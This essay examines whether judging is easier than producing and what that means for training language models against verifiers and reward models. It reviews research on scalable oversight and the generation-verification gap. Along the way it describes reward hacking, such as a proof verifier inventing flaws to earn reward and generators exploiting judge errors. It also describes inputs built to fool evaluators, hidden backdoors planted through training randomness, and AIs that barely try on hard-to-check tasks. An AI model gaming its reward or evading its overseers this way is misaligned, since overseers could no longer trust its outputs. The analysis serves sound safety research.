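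The formula assumes that the reward function stays fixed during training. A program always gives the same output the same score, and a frozen model does too, apart from sampling noise. If developers retrain the judge on the generator's new outputs, the optimum changes while the generator is still being trained toward it.

Training on a judge's score makes no use of its written critique, so a judge can be an adequate reward model and still explain its scores badly. Shao and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a verifier to predict experts' scores for proofs. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws in each critique were real, and included its assessment in the verifier's reward. The second model's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to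 0.96, but the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so a generator trained only on those scores would have gained nothing from the better critiques.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a program verifier's explanations in the reward. Program verifiers try to prove that code meets its specification and output explanations for their decisions, so the reward can be more informative than pass or fail. Training raised the model's success rate on DafnyBench, a set of program verification tasks, from 66.1% to 93.5%.

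### Is the distinction only a matter of words?

One could object that the argument ignores a useful distinction between a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and a verifier, which checks whether an output meets a criterion. Lambert contrasts explaining opportunity cost, which has no definitive right answer, with summing the primes below 20, which a program can check.

A preference reward model and a correctness verifier are different, but the optimiser uses their scores in the same way. If both give the persuasive wrong answer a 1, its share rises to 0.21 in either case.

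Mistakes are easier to identify in a judge of correctness than in a judge of quality. If a verifier wrongly accepts a proof, an expert can point to the broken step. If it gives a letter of condolence a score of 3.2, an expert can only disagree or show that most readers do. Developers can therefore measure a correctness verifier's error rate more directly and reduce it with better labels.

Whether a program or a learned model computes the reward probably matters more for reliability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that developers can work out what a program is pushing the generator towards, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the generator can find and exploit. A universal verifier has to be a learned model, at least for tasks that no program can check, so on those tasks it has the same weakness even if all its labels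 recorded correctness.

"Reward model" also refers to a model's role in training rather than a type of model. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the model being trained is a verifier of mathematical proofs. The verifier is therefore the generator in that run, and another language model serves as its reward model by grading each of its assessments 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.

### Verifiers that are not reward models

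A verifier acts as a reward model only if its judgements are used to train a generator. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a generator by imitation and then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This best-of-N selection improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but the verifier's scores never changed the generator's weights.

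Best-of-N can nevertheless give almost the same outputs as training. In the three-answer example, suppose a program draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. With the accurate verifier, it returns the right answer unless all four draws are wrong, which gives a probability of $1 - 0.7^4$, or 0.76. The probabilities of all three answers match those of the trained generator. With the mistaken verifier, the program returns the right answer 65% of the time and the persuasive one 22% of the time, compared with 62% and 21% after training.

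*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes a similar comparison using actual reward models. The researchers reweighted 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt with the optimal-generator formula, which imitates ideal training without updating the model. As they trained the reward model on more comparisons, the gold score, a more trusted measure of quality, improved along the same type of curve as with best-of-N.

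Best-of-N uses even less information from the verifier than training does, because only the order of the scores matters. Doubling or squaring a set of positive scores leaves the same output on top. But best-of-N is still vulnerable to the verifier's errors, as in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment with short programs. When Cobbe and colleagues used a smaller verifier to choose from increasing numbers of solutions, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then also began to fall.

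Developers can also use a verifier as a filter, discarding the outputs it rejects and training the generator to imitate the rest. This is very close to using the verifier as a reward model, because imitating only the accepted outputs gives the same first update as reinforcement learning with scores of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Lambert similarly describes STaR, a 2022 method that filtered a model's reasoning by its final answers, as an approximation of the policy gradient, the basic reinforcement learning update. In the example, a generator that perfectly imitated everything the mistaken verifier accepted would give the right answer 75% of the time and the persuasive one 25% of the time, just as it would after reinforcement learning with almost no KL penalty. A filter is less like a reward model when it cleans human writing, because the generator did not produce those outputs.

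A reward uses only the score from a judgement, but revision can also use the written critique. A score of 0.5 shows that a proof has a problem, and the critique can identify the step that fails. For the hardest contest problems, Shao and colleagues began with 64 proofs and 64 written analyses of each, all from a single model. In each round, they kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight analyses, favouring those that reported errors. The model then wrote a new proof from each pair of proof and analysis. They repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks, without changing the model's weights. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as many as OpenAI's experimental model.

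## The argument that judging is easier than producing

In Shao and colleagues' revision loop, one model both wrote and critiqued the proofs, which could only work because it found faults in its own writing. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning similarly need a verifier that can recognise when an output is better than the generator's usual ones. Many researchers expect verifiers to do this because verification is supposed to be easier than generation, but that phrase covers at least four different claims.

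### Four claims under one slogan

The computational claim is that checking an answer takes fewer steps than finding it. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, takes 24 divisions, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

The statistical claim is that a learner needs fewer examples to become a good judge than to become a good producer. After tasting twenty labelled wines, someone may be able to tell a corked bottle from a sound one and still have no idea how to make wine. The claim is about the amount of training data, and a judge that learned from few examples could still be slow to run.

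For factual questions, the argument is that recognition is easier than recall. Many people who cannot name the capital of Burkina Faso will pick Ouagadougou from a list of four cities. The list helps them because they half-remember the answer, so it does not help someone who has never heard of the city.

The aesthetic claim is that people can recognise good work they could not make themselves. Many readers who could never write a good novel can tell when they are reading one, provided readers broadly agree on what a good novel is.

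Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others. Even if checking a factorization is easier than finding one, that is little reason to think that judging a novel is easier than writing one. A universal verifier would face tasks of all four kinds, but the mathematics that people usually cite to argue that judging is easier than producing concerns only the computational claim.

### P and NP

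Suppose a map shows $n$ towns and the roads between them, and a driver wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking that a proposed trip includes every town once and that a road joins each town to the next takes about $n$ steps. Finding a trip is much harder. Twenty towns allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible round trips, which would take a computer two years to go through at a billion per second. Thirty towns would take 140 trillion years. A cleverer method, known since 1962, needs roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps, or 16 minutes for thirty towns at the same speed. But a hundred towns would still take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ years, while checking a proposed trip would take about a hundred steps.

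Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than $n^k$ for some fixed $k$. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, explains, P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a yes-or-no question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker $C$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

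$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ satisfies } C(x,w) = 1$$

The string $w$ is a witness. For the question "Does this map have a Hamiltonian cycle?", the witness is the cycle itself. The definition requires witnesses only for yes answers. Showing a Hamiltonian cycle proves that the map has one, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof of a no answer for every map that lacks one.

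Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. Whether the two classes are equal has been an open question since 1971. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they are not. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes three theorems that each rule out a family of possible proofs.

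In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, hours apart, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this means circuits using only addition and multiplication cannot compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant, at a size polynomial in the size of the matrix. Complexity theorists had long regarded this result as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, but it does not settle whether P ≠ NP.

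A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no polynomial-time algorithm solves certain problems whose solutions are quick to check. Hamiltonian cycle would be one of them, because a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. That would be a real gap between checking and finding, but a limited one:

- It would not apply to every problem in NP. Sorting a list is easy to do and easy to check.
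- It would concern the worst cases as problems grow. Most maps of a given size might still be easy.
- It would not show that any particular problem outside the hardest group is difficult. Factoring, for example, might turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.
- It would have no bearing on tasks whose solutions are hard to check, because NP leaves them out from the start.

Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P = NP need not make finding a solution as easy in practice as checking one. If checking took $n$ steps and finding took $n^{100}$, both would be polynomial, but nobody could find solutions even for $n = 10$.

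### Leike's case from everyday life

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for the much broader principle that evaluation is generally easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), he wanted AI systems to do most of the research on making AI systems behave as people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating the results. This plan makes sense only if evaluating research is easier than doing it. Leike offered five kinds of evidence for the general principle.

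Leike's first example is formal problems, for which he cites P ≠ NP and practical experience with tasks such as proof search. His second is games, where spectators can tell who is winning a football match from the scoreboard, though hardly any of them could play at that level. Third, shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Fourth, companies evaluate employees with far less effort than the employees put into their jobs, and if those evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

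The fifth example is academic peer review, the only one with figures. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. In an experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers and agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

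The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on $0.25^2 + 0.75^2$, or about 63%, of them. The reviewers therefore covered about two fifths of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, which is still a meaningful signal for about one hundredth of the effort. But agreement doesn't show that their decisions were correct, since two committees can share the same fashions and miss the same errors. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing papers that get into NeurIPS, which may still contain errors.

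The examples from games and products have a different weakness, since they are not a random sample of tasks. Leike explains that a sport is worth watching only if the audience can tell who is ahead, so sports that are hard to judge never become popular. Similarly, low-quality products often flood the market when buyers can't judge quality, as with nutritional supplements that only a laboratory can test. These examples show that many valuable tasks are easier to judge than to do, but not that this is likely for a task nobody has selected for being easy to judge.

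Leike also gives examples where judging is harder than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than determining whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Two caveats matter more for training. First, inputs designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Go programs that play far better than any human still lose to simple tricks, and someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model. A reviewer who didn't know about that attack would miss it when reading the training code. Second, getting feedback from the real world can be unsafe. Reviewing code is easy partly because the reviewer can run it, but code that may contain an attack isn't safe to run until someone has reviewed it. Leike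 concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

Leike repeated the principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, this time applying it to "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, and the post *Alignment is not solved* (2026) neither restates nor withdraws the principle. In the post, Leike is more optimistic than ever, but for other reasons. One is that people can still read and understand what models produce. Another is that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment research, so automated researchers can work on those areas first.

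The post also reports that Leike's team spent much of 2025 on overseeing "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack crisp criteria, and made little progress. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques built on reasoning gave no advantage. The plan's doctrine is the same, but its emphasis has shifted since 2022 from evaluation being easier in general, and in 2026 it relies more on choosing work that someone has already made measurable.

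### Wei's law and its conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei (not the Alexander Wei who led OpenAI's olympiad work) treats ease of verification as something that varies from task to task. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The law has a bolder second half, which is that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

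1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem, not just pass or fail them.

The second and third conditions determine how many updates are practical in a training run, and the fourth and fifth determine how much the model learns from each one. The fifth addresses the problem of a group of outputs that all get the same score. Wei notes that most benchmarks don't meet it, because they mark each answer right or wrong, and suggests averaging those marks over many examples. The average is a smooth measure of how good a model is, but it gives the optimiser no way to rank four failed attempts at one problem.

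Google's AlphaEvolve, essentially a sophisticated guess-and-check system, worked on finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. This puzzle meets all five conditions. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

For many tasks, checking is not much easier than producing. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Working through somebody else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can even take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes far longer than proposing one.

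Wei also observes that preparation can make judging easier. An answer key makes any final answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. For "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but a correct answer may not be on it. In each case, someone does the hard part of judging once, in advance, and the verifier reuses that work on thousands of outputs.

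Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. As Wei acknowledges, though, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have been unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare against. More recent observations of hard-to-verify tasks also fit the law. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. This is one user's impression, but it agrees with Leike's report on fuzzy tasks.

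The law describes what happens if a task is easy to verify, so it does not support the idea that judging is generally easier than producing. A universal verifier is a proposal to make every task easy to verify, but whether anyone can build one is a separate question.

How much a verifier helps also depends on what it can judge. Suppose a safe has a ten-digit code. If a verifier can judge only complete codes, finding the right one can take ten billion tries. If it can tell whether the digits so far are correct, the search takes at most ten tries per digit, or a hundred in all. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that, even in simple settings, a verifier of partial outputs can similarly make an intractable generation problem tractable for a language model. But partial outputs can be much harder to judge than finished ones. For example, deciding whether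 the first three towns of a route can be extended to a Hamiltonian cycle is about as hard as finding such a cycle.

### Wentworth's halting program

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that the slogan seems plausible because of a biased choice of problems. People who think about P and NP see that solutions are easier to check than to find, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. This shows only that when verification is easy, it is often easier than generation.

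Wentworth's counterexample uses the property "this program eventually halts". The generator only has to write one program that halts, such as one that prints "hello". The verifier has to check whether a given program halts, and Turing's theorem rules out any method that works for every program. Generating is easier here because the generator can stick to well-understood programs, while the verifier must handle any program it is given.

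A verifier can check an answer by solving the task itself and comparing results when there is only one right answer, as with 17 × 24. But writing its own halting program doesn't show whether a different program halts. The same problem arises with essays, business plans and most of the other tasks for which people want a universal verifier.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, replied that the example depends on borderline cases. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile. Someone given a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to judge it, but could also ask for a taller pile. If someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, they should send it back. Christiano thought the intuition behind the slogan came from ordinary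 delegation, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it.

Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is adversarial inputs rather than borderline ones. A verifier has to work for every input, and somebody trying to beat it will search for flawed inputs that look fine. The verifier won't send those back, because it won't notice anything odd about them. On this view, hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence, and reviewing is easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

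Christiano pointed out that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation doesn't require perfection, since a meaningful chance of catching a problem is often enough. Christiano agreed that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can hide one flaw anywhere in a program and the defender must search all of it. But the slogan also applies to checking a reported flaw. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, yet confirming a hole is usually easy once someone has correctly pointed it out. A second AI system could search for holes, and people would only have to check what it found. Christiano asked for a counterexample in which a program's vulnerability is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

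Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples if they existed, because the audience would be unable to follow them and so would not count them. Never having seen a convincing case is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare. Wentworth cited juries as indirect evidence because their unreliability suggests that one side can expose a flaw in the other's argument without the jurors recognizing it. Another participant answered that juries can be unreliable for other reasons.

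Christiano's last reply was that difficulty comes in degrees, so people can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Software also has an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

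This seems a good answer to Wentworth's point about missing evidence, at least for software, but few other fields have a test as decisive as a successful break-in. A different commenter raised a problem that the answer does not address. Confirming a particular flaw does not show that there are no others. An AI could report many bugs, and a programmer could fix each one, without anyone establishing that the program does what its owner wants.

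The commenter's point parallels the definition of NP. A flaw is a witness that a program is flawed, but the claim that a program has no flaws covers every line and every input, and may have no short witness. A critic that searches and finds nothing gives some evidence for that claim, but how much depends on how often it catches flaws. If one program in ten is flawed, and the critic never raises a false alarm but finds 90% of flaws, about 1% of the programs that pass are flawed. If it finds only 10%, about 9% of those that pass are flawed, barely fewer than before the check. Training can lower the critic's success rate on a generator's programs, because it reinforces the flaws that the critic misses.

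Wentworth later called this disagreement the main difference between their views of AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano considers verification "easy" in some general sense, which is a stronger claim than saying it is easier than generation. Checking a chair is much easier than building one, since anybody can sit down and see whether it holds, but some flaws are harder to spot. Wentworth gives the example of a chair, desk and screen placed so that the user's neck is at an awkward angle. The user doesn't notice the angle, and when their neck later gets sore, it takes some work to find the cause. Noticing the flaw may still take less effort than designing a better chair, so the weaker claim can hold even though the buyer missed the flaw.

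Training requires judging to be easy enough to do at scale, not just easier than producing. If writing a research paper takes 1,000 hours and checking it properly takes 100, checking is ten times faster but still takes far too long for a training run that scores tens of thousands of outputs.

### Supplying the factors

Whether judging is easier than producing depends heavily on what the generator gives the verifier. Suppose someone picks two 1,000-digit primes and multiplies them. This takes little time, because fast tests can identify primes of that size. If a second person receives only the 2,000-digit product and has to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, the only known general method is to factor it, which is practically impossible.

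If the first person sends the two primes along with the product, verification becomes easy as well, because the second person can multiply the primes and run a fast primality test on each.

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the product of 1,000-digit primes to illustrate that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

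| Task | What the verifier receives | Generator's work | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a given product | The two primes | Infeasible | Seconds |
| Make a number with exactly two prime factors | The number only | Seconds | Infeasible |
| Make such a number and show its factors | The number and the two primes | Seconds | Seconds |

This assumes that factoring stays hard. Rumours spread in late November 2026 that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor. According to Quanta Magazine, the result concerned a different, little-used cipher and would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

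The factors are a witness, and asking for a witness also makes judging easier in several of the other counterexamples. For the halting example, the witness is a formal proof that the program halts. If the generator supplies the picture of the dog and the encryption key, the verifier can encrypt the picture and compare the result with the encrypted picture it was given. Sun, Barrett and Koyejo propose in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* that every claim that code is correct should come with a witness that a machine can check against a formal specification.

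Unlike Wei's answer keys, which the verifier can trust because developers supply them, a witness comes from the generator. It is therefore useful only if the verifier can check it without trusting the generator, as it can check a number's proposed factors by multiplying them.

Leike considers a case where the generator has no witness to offer. A model writes code that relies on some large number being prime, and the model is right, but only through an "intuition" that it can't back up. Leike would throw the code away whether or not the model is being honest. This is a form of the legibility tax, because people then have to use something slower or do the task themselves. Under the same rule, people would have to throw away every letter of condolence a model wrote, because the model could attach nothing to the letter that would prove it tactful.

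### Judging without being able to produce

In the semiprime and halting examples, producing is easier than judging. But even on tasks where judging is easier, a model might not be able to learn to judge well without learning to do the task itself. If so, training a verifier for problems the generator cannot solve would be as hard as training a generator that could solve them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a case in which the doubt looks especially strong. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities serve as its scores:

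$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This score comes from rearranging the optimal-generator formula and dropping a constant that depends only on the prompt. An output gets a high score if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. Raising the score of correct answers therefore raises the probability that the model writes them, so it may seem that the model cannot become a good judge without becoming a good producer.

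Razin and colleagues proved that it can. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if, for every prompt, each correct answer scores at least $\delta$ more than each incorrect one. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct answers. Their theorem is that an implicit reward model can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if

$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

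for every prompt. A short construction shows why. Start with the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect answers alone, and divide everything by the new total. The division shifts all the scores for a prompt equally, so correct answers score exactly $\delta$ more than incorrect ones. And because the new total is at least 1, the probability of a correct answer has grown by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

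With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model does so at most about once in 45 million. The new model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, yet almost never writes a correct answer. Razin and colleagues also state this result for prompts of increasing length. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than polynomially as prompts get longer. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, the perfect verifier built from it need not be one either.

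The theorem shows that such a model exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so the researchers also ran an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. They trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on prompts that each described a graph with at least one such cycle. Each prompt came with two orderings of the graph's points, one that formed a cycle and one that didn't. On new graphs, the implicit reward model scored the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time. An ordinary reward model, with a separate layer for the score, did so 98.0% of the time. When the researchers used the implicit reward model to generate cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

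Implicit reward models often do worse than ordinary ones on other tasks. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit models' greater reliance on surface wording rather than to any need to learn generation. The result removes, in principle, the objection that a universal verifier must be able to do a task in order to judge it. But the experiment used a task with an exact definition and unlimited correct labels, and the incorrect orderings did not come from a generator trained to fool the judge.

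A verifier this far ahead of its generator may also be of little use for training. If a generator writes a correct cycle once in 45 million attempts, a run that scores 60,000 outputs will almost certainly contain none. If the verifier scored correct cycles 1 and everything else 0, all the outputs would then score 0 and every advantage would be zero. Training needs a verifier that is ahead of the generator, but it also needs the generator to sometimes write an output that the verifier scores above the others.

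### The version that training needs

Training against a universal verifier does not require judging to be easier than producing in general. What it requires can be stated exactly in an idealised case. For a single prompt, let $u(y)$ be the true quality of an output and let $\pi_\beta$ be the optimal generator for the verifier's score $r$ at penalty coefficient $\beta$. Differentiating the formula for that generator gives

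$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}[u(y)] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}\big(u(y),\, r(y)\big)$$

As developers loosen the penalty, quality improves as long as the verifier's scores correlate with true quality among the generator's current outputs. With the earlier verifier, which scored the right answer 1 and the persuasive wrong answer 1.1, the right answer's share first climbs from 0.30 to about 0.65. By then the plainly wrong answer has almost disappeared, so further training makes the generator worse, mainly by replacing right answers with persuasive wrong ones.

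Training therefore requires that, on every kind of task in the training set, the verifier can tell better outputs from worse ones among the generator's current attempts, that it can keep doing so as those attempts change, and that its judgements are practical to make tens of thousands of times. This is a weaker requirement than Wentworth's, because the verifier need not be right about every possible input. It is stronger than Leike's examples support, because conference reviewers and smartphone buyers mostly judge things that nobody has optimised against their blind spots for thousands of rounds. Knowing whether P = NP would not settle whether a verifier meets the requirement. A verifier that is given the factors can meet it on numbers it could never factor, but it can fail on a letter of condolence that it could have written well itself.

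## How well language models judge compared with how well they produce

To measure whether a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, researchers can have it answer a set of questions and then judge proposed answers to the same questions. The difference between its two scores is the generation-verification gap.

### Measuring the gap

The raw scores aren't comparable, because luck helps a judge much more. A model that knows nothing about Burkina Faso will almost never name its capital, but it can answer "Is it Ouagadougou?" correctly half the time by tossing a coin. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore subtract the score that a judge could get without reading the answers. If a share $\alpha$ of the proposed answers are wrong, the corrected judging score is

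$$(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + \alpha\, P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

If one in ten proposed answers is wrong, a judge that accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time but scores 0. If half are wrong, a judge has to be correct more than 50% of the time to score above 0.

A model's score as a judge also depends on where the wrong answers come from. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Rejecting "Banana" requires only knowing that capitals are cities, so a researcher could make almost any model look like a good judge by choosing obviously wrong answers.

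A language model's accuracy as a judge can depend heavily on how subtle the errors are. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, asked GPT-4 to pick the correct summary of a document from several candidates. It was right 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off topic, and 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People were accurate in both cases.

The study's main result was that on 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both wrote better answers than people but were worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. This is a comparison with people, so it doesn't show that the models judged worse than they produced. Davidson and colleagues found that models judged better than they produced. They think the two studies test different kinds of task, but leave open why the gaps point in opposite directions.

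### Learning and forgetting invented facts

Studying how a gap arises is hard with real facts, because nobody knows how often each one appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained eight models on them: a smaller and a larger version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with between 3 and 14 billion weights.

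The training text contained only statements. In the tests, a model had to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. The researchers asked each judging question in two forms, "Is this correct?" and "Is this incorrect?", so that a tendency to agree wouldn't raise a model's score. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check that the models hadn't learned to link it to every disease.

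All the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For part of training, a model could judge well above chance but almost never name the right answer. The gap between judging and producing usually closed with more training as both scores approached their maximum, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

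The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their accuracy at judging those facts declined more slowly and levelled off well above their accuracy at producing them. It declined least in the larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

In the last phase, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence, as if the cure for the disease had changed. The models began to give the new answer and almost never produced the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and note that the training data included no statement that the old answer was wrong. Real updates rarely include one either, so a verifier with updated knowledge might still reward a generator for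 outdated answers.

### Real facts and frontier models

Davidson and colleagues also tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They chose three subjects, some of which people write about more than others: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. To make wrong answers, they changed index values by up to 2% and scores by up to ten points, and replaced two of the five main lottery numbers.

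The pattern resembled the one for invented facts. Models could neither produce nor judge the most obscure facts. They could judge somewhat better-known facts but not reliably produce them, and could do both for the best-known facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice gives the right score for one of these games and Bob gives a wrong one. If GPT 5.4 judges both scores, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

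Averaged over all three subjects, GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the answers and judged 73% correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65% and judged 83% correctly. These judging figures are not corrected for chance. A model that recognised only the facts it could produce and guessed at random on the rest would judge 72.5% and 82.5% correctly, so chance can account for almost the whole average gap. It can also account for the wider gap in smaller models. The gap grew from 18 points in the largest Gemini 3 model to 31 in the smallest, and random guessing predicts 17.5 and 32. On the 2013 basketball games, however, GPT 5.4 judged 84% correctly, while random guessing predicts 75%, so there does seem to be a real gap of about nine points for moderately obscure facts.

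More reasoning didn't clearly make the models better judges. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted more right answers (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61% instead of 64%). The smaller GPT 5.4 Mini rejected 43% of wrong answers instead of 54%, while how well it produced answers barely changed.

The models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given chart position a week earlier or later than the week in question than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

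GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false index value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using another company's model as the verifier may therefore catch fewer of a generator's mistakes than a developer might hope.

### Filtering a model's own answers

For training, the wrong answers that matter are the ones the generator writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's accuracy rises when it keeps only the answers that it rates highly itself:

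$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers it keeps} - \text{accuracy of all its answers}$$

The gap is zero for a judge that accepts every answer or accepts answers at random, so this measure needs no separate correction for chance. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, judging was no better than producing. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. A model that writes a wrong answer because it has the fact wrong will probably accept that answer when judging it.

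A problem that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid should be easier than solving the puzzle, since it only means looking for repeated numbers. On 4 × 4 puzzles, filtering answers raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. But the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, even though their instructions explained how to check a grid.

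Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and judge. Filtering helped more when the judge was larger and less when the generator was larger, as larger generators made mistakes that were harder to spot. When they repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gain from filtering almost disappeared within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

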